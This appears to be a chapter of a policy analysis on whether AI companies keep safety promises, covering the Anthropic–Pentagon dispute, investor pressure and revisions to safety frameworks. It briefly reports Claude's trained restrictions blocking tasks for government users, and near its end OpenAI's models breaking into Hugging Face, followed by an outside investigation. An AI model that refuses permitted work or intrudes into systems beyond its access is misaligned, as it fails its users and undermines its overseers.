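One objection to boycotts is that they reward companies for looking good, whether or not they behave well. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), a study of 221 boycotts, supports this objection. It found that companies responded by making more public claims about their good works, and that the increase was larger when a boycott attracted more press attention. Such claims need not address the complaint. For example, an AI company accused of skipping safety tests could announce a large gift to medical research and get better headlines without running any more tests.

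Some companies also make their behaviour harder to see. *The Boycott That Sunk Bill O’Reilly Has a Dangerous Downside* (Werner, 2017) describes research in which boycotted companies kept approaching politicians but used methods that required less disclosure. Boycotts may therefore encourage companies to hide more if users punish only what they can see.

Claude's surge is evidence on the other side. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests it showed that Anthropic's mission and commercial success were more closely linked than critics had assumed. Anthropic had risked losing a valuable contract by refusing the Pentagon, which is much harder to fake than an advertisement, and many people rewarded it. But the refusal was unusually easy to reward because it was on the front pages and a competitor made the opposite decision within hours. A company that quietly delays a model to finish testing it gets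 no such surge, because hardly anyone knows what it gave up.

In March, QuitGPT recommended Gemini as well as Claude, although Google had not refused the Pentagon's terms. Google's classified contract in April included a term much like the one for which QuitGPT had condemned OpenAI. Anyone who had switched to Gemini to avoid paying for military AI would have needed to switch again within two months. In June, Everything-PR still listed Gemini among the campaign's suggested alternatives.

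## Large customers, investors and partners

A large customer can punish a company with one decision, while users can do so only if a great many of them act at once. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. About 417,000 people paying $20 a month would have to cancel to cost Anthropic as much per year as losing the full agreement.

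Large customers and investors also negotiate their own contracts, so they can write a company's promise into the contract, ask for evidence that the company is keeping it, and sue if it does not. But they can also demand that the company drop the promise as a condition of the deal. In the earlier test, a partner who wants a promise kept raises *q* and *L*, the chance and size of a penalty for breaking it. A partner who wants it dropped raises *K*, the cost of keeping it, as the Pentagon did for Anthropic in 2026.

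### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for the Pentagon by January 2026 to allow offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. The company still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

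In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to help with research on their reliability. Anthropic could therefore lift the weapons restriction later without contradicting itself, if it decided that the technology had improved enough.

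Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Scientific American reported that a senior official had already told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price".

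Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: its technology may not be used to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in "social credit" systems that score citizens. The company argued that its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's because it did not rely mainly on a usage policy.

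| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon may do | Anything the usage policy allows, which excludes the two prohibited uses | Anything lawful, within limits that mostly refer to existing laws and policies |
| Where the model runs | On systems belonging to the Pentagon or its contractors | Only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
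| Whether the company can detect a forbidden use | No, it cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model | Yes, according to OpenAI, through software and staff with security clearance |

OpenAI has a good point about detection, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and would have relied on the Pentagon to respect the contract. But OpenAI's written limits are weaker than its red lines. The clause on weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the rules as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published clause gives a date for a directive on testing autonomous systems, but none for the policies that require human control. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the clause refers to whatever policy is in force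 at the time.

The first version of the agreement also did not rule out the purchase of personal data, which Amodei had warned about. The amendment Altman promised after the protests came on 2 March and prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement.

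Amodei told his employees in an internal message that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He apologised for the message after it leaked. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The law at issue in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims.

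Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, and had denied the company a proper chance to respond first. She noted that officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply the product he was calling a danger. On 4 March, the day after he signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei about their contract talks: "I think we are very close here." Lin also noted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from another supplier.

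The second law, passed in 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a panel of the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision by two votes to one. The majority observed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use, but the majority thought the episode had left the Pentagon with reasonable doubts about whether Claude would work when needed.

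Anthropic argued that it had no hostile intent and could not switch off a model the Pentagon was already using. The majority replied that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions, which Anthropic would train. The majority also rejected the free speech claim because it believed the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that Anthropic's campaigning for AI regulation had played no part.

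Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for people who act by deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar objection in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). If the decision stands, any supplier that keeps a limit the Pentagon dislikes could lose much more than one contract.

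On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. For now Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts. Defence contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work but may use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk reported in April, when the appeals court first refused to suspend the ban.

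### What the refusal cost

The refusal is unusually good evidence about a commitment because Hegseth had told Amodei the consequences two days before Amodei refused. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have saved the contract and prevented the ban.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for Anthropic's total loss, but the $200 million contract is the smallest part of it. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions would eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had a reason to stress the damage in this forecast, because it was asking a judge to stop the measures. Lin's order of 26 March lifted the broadest restrictions after about four weeks, so the actual loss was probably much smaller than forecast.

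By then, more than 100 business customers had already contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Amodei could not have known in February, when the government was threatening to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor, whether refusing would eventually pay for itself. The refusal did attract users and favourable publicity, and by November investors were willing to put more than $100 billion into the company. But new subscribers alone could hardly have covered the loss Anthropic forecast. If "multiple billions" meant $2 billion, the company would have needed about 8.3 million more people paying $20 a month for a year. Business customers who admired the decision may have brought in much more, but no published figures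 separate their spending from Anthropic's other growth.

Anthropic also had more bargaining power than most suppliers. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A company with an ordinary product might not have been able to keep the same promise for long.

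The case is strong evidence that Anthropic would lose a great deal of money rather than allow those two uses. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would keep promises that restrict its own development work, because refusing the Pentagon did not require the company to delay a model or let a competitor overtake it.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's supporters argue that a private company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that military control belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a practical argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little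 attention to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans an operation around a piece of software needs to know that its maker will not object during the operation.

This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that blocks lawful surveillance could later block something the public wants. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operational decisions and was concerned only with two broad kinds of use. But a Pentagon official said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time to ask for an exception.

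The argument gives the government a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose suppliers who shared its views and offered to help it move to a new one. The Pentagon's objection to outside control is also hard to reconcile with its OpenAI agreement, under which OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its technical safeguards and runs the model itself. OpenAI could probably interrupt a military task more easily than Anthropic could. The main difference is that OpenAI had accepted the government's principle that all lawful uses are allowed.

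Congress could decide when the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Companies would then have less reason to write their own rules, and the public would have some say in the rules.

### Investors who set conditions

Investors can make far more money depend on a demand than the Pentagon did. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. SoftBank disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of that year. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 had reportedly secured the right to convert it into debt if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years.

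These conditions put pressure on OpenAI's 2019 promise to limit how much its investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares, whose value has no limit. OpenAI finished the restructuring about two months before SoftBank's deadline, and SoftBank paid in full.

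Investors did not get everything OpenAI had first proposed, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the nonprofit keep control. SoftBank accepted this, since its terms had set a deadline for a new structure but evidently did not require the nonprofit to give up power. The two states could protect the nonprofit's control partly because OpenAI needed their cooperation to get the money.

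Microsoft had even more influence over the restructuring, which could not go ahead without its consent. It had already shown in November 2023 that it could help to undo a decision by OpenAI's board. It gave up its observer's seat on that board in July 2024, but the agreement it signed in October 2025 was worth much more:

- **What Microsoft gained.** Its rights to use OpenAI's models and products now run until 2032, even if OpenAI develops AGI before then. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud computing services, and Microsoft may now pursue AGI by itself or with other partners.
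- **What Microsoft gave up.** It lost the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, so OpenAI can more easily buy from its competitors.

OpenAI had said that its nonprofit's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI, to keep the most powerful technology out of a commercial deal. Under the 2025 agreement, an independent panel of experts must confirm any announcement that OpenAI has reached AGI. A panel may well judge this more fairly than a board whose company would benefit from the answer. But the nonprofit lost a power that OpenAI had presented as a protection for the public, and the public had no part in the negotiations.

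Some investors want companies to keep their limits. A group that included the Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But filing a brief requires very little of an investor, and none of these groups could offer or withhold $20 billion.

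### Stockholder proposals

Investors too small to negotiate their own terms can put a proposal to a vote at a listed company's annual meeting. Several have asked for reports on the risks of AI.

| Company | Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Approximate votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | A report on false information created or spread with AI | 21% |
| Meta | May 2024 | A similar report | 17% |
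| Alphabet | June 2024 | A similar report | 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | A report on how it obtains data to train AI | 36% |

All four failed. The results at Meta and Alphabet understate how much support the proposals had among ordinary investors, because of the founders' extra votes. If Zuckerberg cast his 61% of Meta's votes against the proposal and everyone else took part, it won about

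17% ÷ 39% ≈ 44%

of the remaining votes. The same calculation for Alphabet gives about 38%.

Even a majority vote would usually not have bound the companies, since most such proposals are advisory. A large minority can still worry directors who need the same stockholders to re-elect them, but this hardly applies to directors whose seats depend on Zuckerberg. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the first vote. The vote probably does not explain the report, since Microsoft had promised one in July 2023.

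The four proposals were also modest, and none would have required a company to test a model or delay its release. They are useful mainly because directors must give a public reason for refusing, which others can quote if the risk later proves real.

### What a stock market listing changes

Once an AI company is listed on a stock exchange, investors may be able to claim damages for some broken promises. Under American securities law, they can sue if a company misleads them about something important and they lose money when the truth comes out. If a listed company says it tested every model before release, and documents later show that it skipped half the tests, investors who bought shares in the meantime may have a case.

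The possible penalty grows with the company, unlike a fixed fine. If news of the skipped tests reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by 2%, its stockholders would lose $20 billion on paper. They could recover only part of that in court, but the sum would be large enough to matter to the directors.

This protection has large gaps. Courts usually treat a vague statement such as "safety is our highest priority" as advertising that no sensible investor would rely on. A company can also drop a promise without misleading anyone by announcing the change. And the law compensates only investors. If skipping the tests leads to a profitable launch and the share price never falls, stockholders have no loss to claim, even if the model has put other people in danger.

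Listed companies also have to publish their results every three months. Suppose a company expects $3 billion from a new model this quarter and delays it by six weeks for more safety tests. A private company could explain the delay to a few large investors who understand the reason, but a listed one may have to report lower sales than analysts predicted, and its share price may fall the same day. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 American financial executives for a study published in 2005, and 78% said they would sacrifice some long-term value to keep earnings smooth. The survey was not about safety, but the long-term value of a safety delay is easy to sacrifice because it may never be visible.

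Even founders who control the votes cannot ignore a bad quarter, because they pay their researchers partly in shares, and a competitor with a rising share price can offer those researchers more.

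## Voluntary safety commitments and how well they are kept

Investors can sue over a safety promise only if it is precise enough for a court to tell whether the company broke it. Users, employees and journalists need the same precision before they can object. A voluntary commitment is a commitment that no law obliged the company to make. It may be a promise to a government, or a rule in the company's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level. Four questions help to judge how much such a promise is worth:

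1. Is it specific?
2. Can outsiders check it?
3. Who can change it?
4. What follows a breach?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains a fairly strong promise about the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft by criminal gangs and most other attackers. If a model still in training became as capable as one that needed these protections, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Leading AI companies made a much weaker promise in the list of commitments they gave the White House in 2023, which included "working to proactively manage the risks of AI".

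| Question | Anthropic's promise to pause | The promise to the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Is it specific? | Yes, it names a trigger and an action | No, almost any safety work would count |
| Can outsiders check it? | Only partly, because Anthropic does the measuring and publishes summaries | No, they would not know what to look for |
| Who can change it? | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Each company decides what it means |
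| What follows a breach? | An internal investigation and a report to the board | Nothing |

The promise to pause is strong only on the first question. Anthropic tested its own models, judged its own security and could rewrite the rule, which it did nine months later.

### What the scores measure

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine others joined later. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. One indicator, for example, is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

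The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. The average there was 17%, or about 8 of 48 possible points (three per company). Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

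A company that scored zero for protecting its model weights may still have protected them. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published, although just one of the eight commitments required publication, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some of the 16 companies mostly do not develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. A high score can also mislead, because a company can earn the point for advancing AI safety research without showing how much it did or whether it would have done the same without the promise. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publicly report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done to keep it.

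The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices, including some they never promised. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. Anthropic finished slightly ahead of OpenAI, whereas OpenAI ranked higher in the White House study, so small gaps between the leading companies may depend mostly on which questions the judges ask.

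At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Four more joined later. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks by early 2026, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. xAI had only a draft by the February 2025 deadline, then missed its own date for finishing it.

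The published frameworks are also weak by the standards of other dangerous industries. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in those industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers found that companies generally failed to specify how capable a model would have to become before the company would pause development.

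None of these scores shows whether a company will keep a promise that has become expensive. OpenAI's 83.3% was based on documents published by the end of 2024. Earlier that year, former staff had accused the company of failing to keep a much more expensive pledge, which was not on the White House list.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years.

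The pledge was less specific than the 20% figure suggests. The words "to date" fixed the amount in mid-2023, so if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not state how much the team would get in any one year, so it could give the team very little at first and still claim to be on course.

OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, when both of its leaders left. Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power, and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups, and Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety. But OpenAI did not show that those groups would receive the promised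 computing power.

Keeping this promise meant giving up chips that OpenAI could have used to build and run products. The company could also easily break it unnoticed, because outsiders cannot see how a company divides its computing power. They learned about the shortfall only when people who had worked there talked to the press.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google broke, or at least stretched, a promise that was much easier to keep. It had told the White House it would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases". On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, to paying subscribers, and within days it let other users try it for free. It published a short document on the model's abilities and safety testing on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, and a longer report later that month.

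Google explained that the March version was "experimental". It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

The White House promise set no deadline and did not define a public release, so Google could argue that it had technically kept the promise. But the report is most useful when people start using the model, and a company that can call any launch experimental can put off reporting for as long as it likes. If Google had finished its tests before the launch, waiting for the report would probably have delayed the launch by no more than a few weeks. Google did not wait, which is a reason to doubt that it would accept a much longer delay.

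### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It later weakened this promise in several steps.

| Version | When Anthropic promised to pause or delay | What competitors' behaviour could change |
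|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safety measures fell behind | Very little. Anthropic could loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe |
| May 2025 | Whenever a model in training needed security that was not yet in place | Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without similar safeguards |
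| February 2026 | If it had a clear lead in developing highly capable models, or if every competitor with such models had strong safety measures | In other situations, Anthropic made no promise to pause |
| July 2026 | As in February, but it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | As in February |

In the 2023 version, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause". This preparation would have made its promise to pause more credible, because a company with enough savings to survive six months without a new model can afford to keep its word. By May 2025 Anthropic promised only to rehearse a pause and to warn "internal stakeholders" that one might happen.

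The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separated the safety measures the company would take regardless of its competitors from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its main argument was that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

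Anthropic (2026) also said that its old thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had also hoped that governments would act before its models reached the most dangerous levels. It said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the security needed at those levels alone.

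Anthropic kept its existing protections and added some new duties. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and these reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer could make such decisions if they informed both bodies beforehand. The trustees gained a veto over some decisions, but the board can change the policy again without their approval, as long as it consults them first.

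Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, meaning that it bound the company in advance against later temptation. He argued that if Anthropic could change the promise at any time, it had never committed to pausing. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

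Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but said he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He had always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and had earlier written that it should include "escape clauses" in case a competitor ignored the rules. That earlier writing supports his claim to have been consistent, but it does not address the complaint about what other employees said. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

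Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They argued that Anthropic was unlikely to have paused, and that it was better to admit this than to leave the promise in place and later use its escape clause. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger very expensive safeguards. But they thought the promise had made it more embarrassing to release an unsafe model, and that a pause would have warned the world in a way that a Risk Report cannot.

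Anthropic says it changed the policy before the problem it feared had arisen. This seems to be true of the pause, but another promise was close to taking effect. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out. If a model crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Two weeks later, the new policy removed both the threshold and the obligation.

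### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI kept its stricter safety framework and published a narrower one beside it. In the stricter one, the Preparedness Framework, which it last updated in April 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached a critical level of danger until it had specified adequate safeguards. In May 2026 it published the narrower one, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Not For Private Gain compared the two.

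| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities | OpenAI will stop developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Included | Mostly excluded |
| Who decides whether a model is too dangerous | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The group has no such responsibility |

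The purpose of the newer document largely explains the difference. OpenAI can be fined under SB 53 for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, so it had good reason to leave out anything the law did not require. Anthropic also keeps a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI has not withdrawn the promises that appear only in the older document, but Not For Private Gain argues that their omission from the newer one casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to them.

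In August 2026, OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its model Astra might have critical cyberattack skills. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not describe the safeguards that a critically dangerous model would need, because the company had planned to add them before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, but by then it had not updated the document for 16 months.

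OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and said it would update the framework to match, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The framework may therefore have helped to slow the work, which is more than most voluntary promises can be shown to have done. But OpenAI was deciding what counted as safe enough while that decision held up a nearly finished model. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need".

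### When a company should be free to revise a promise

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests. The lapse was trivial and the reason was sensible, and a company should be able to change its rules when it learns something new. But Anthropic had set the rule itself, and it didn't need anyone outside the company to agree that the breach was harmless or that the rule should be relaxed.

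If companies really revise their rules because of new knowledge, some revisions should make the rules stricter, even when that is expensive. Anthropic has tightened its policy several times. It added one threshold for models that could speed up AI research and another for models that could help state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it let the trustees ask for an outside review of its Risk Reports. But the new thresholds covered abilities its models did not yet have, and a review need not delay a model. Changes that loosened the policy more often affected rules that could soon have delayed Anthropic's work.

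The argument about competitors is harder to assess. Pausing makes the world safer only if the risk a company's own work adds is greater than the amount by which its place among the leaders lowers the risk from everyone else, for example through its safety research. Suppose a company adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. A pause reduces the total risk by 1 point if the company's presence was lowering the risk from others by 1 point, but increases the total by 1 point if its presence was lowering that risk by 3 points.

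Nobody knows how to measure *a* or *b* well, and the company making the estimate wants to continue. Every developer could also believe that its own *b* is greater than its *a*, in which case none would pause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly addresses this. It lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's. Williams and Freund pointed out that if one company cannot safely slow down alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies a need for stronger laws, and they thought Anthropic should campaign harder for them.

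Anthropic had also anticipated competition. In 2023 it warned against a "race to the bottom" and wrote that dangerous models elsewhere did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It seems to have misjudged how soon governments would act. That is a real change in circumstances, but people had valued the promise partly because it would still apply if nobody else acted.

A revision is easier to trust if the company follows a procedure it announced in advance and makes the change before the promise becomes hard to keep. Every version of Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes, and required the company to publish them. There is no sign that Anthropic broke these rules when it revised the policy in February 2026. OpenAI gave no procedure for changing its Superalignment pledge, and it closed the team that was supposed to receive the computing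 power.

But a company can follow its procedure and still change a rule just before it takes effect. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer covered theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later it activated the standard for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to get around its safeguards as ordinary users. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion if the launch had been a year away.

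Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, such as those that greatly speed up AI progress, and the company has also changed how it defines these models. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarified that AI could make progress much faster than it would otherwise be without crossing this threshold, as long as the overall pace was steady or slowing. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI's help, and AI brings it back to normal, AI has doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not show. A model that can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold.

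The same revision requires at least 200 employees to see a complete Risk Report, where previously all staff with regular security clearance had to see it. That could be less than 4% of the workforce, based on that summer's estimate of 5,567 staff. Anthropic wanted to protect very sensitive information, and it still gives the other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. But fewer people can now check whether the company has left out something important.

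A notice period would make it harder to drop a promise at the last moment. A company could tighten its rules immediately but wait six months before relaxing any, unless an independent body confirms an emergency. It could still correct a mistaken rule, but not in the week when a finished model failed a test. Anthropic has moved slightly in the other direction. Its 2025 policy required it to publish changes before they took effect, but the 2026 version lets it publish them on the same day.

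## Outside auditors and enforceable promises

A notice period for relaxing safety rules helps only if someone outside the company can find out whether it has kept its promise to follow them (verification) and penalize it if it hasn't (enforcement). In the test *K* < *p* × *q* × *L*, verification mainly raises *p*, and enforcement raises *q* and *L*.

Suppose a company could save $100 million by skipping safety tests that it promised to run. All the figures below are invented.

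| Arrangement | Chance of discovery (*p*) | Chance of a penalty (*q*) | Size of the penalty (*L*) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law but no auditor | 5% | 80% | $1 billion | $40 million |
| An auditor but no law | 90% | 30% | $100 million in lost business | $27 million |
| An auditor and a law | 90% | 80% | $1 billion | $720 million |

The company runs the tests only if it faces both an auditor and a law. Without an auditor, the authorities would rarely learn that the company had skipped the tests. If there were an auditor but no law, the public would probably find out, but the company could survive the bad publicity.

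### What an auditor needs

An outside auditor is an organisation that a company allows to check its safety claims. The auditor needs access to the evidence, including evidence the company would prefer to keep private. It also needs independence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines partly as owning no shares in the company it examines. Its pay must not depend on its findings, and it needs the right to publish them, because users and investors can't act on findings they never see.

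An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how honestly they report. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the economists changed several things at once, the result does not show how much of the improvement came from pay alone.

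### The August investigation at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They described their access and its limits in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

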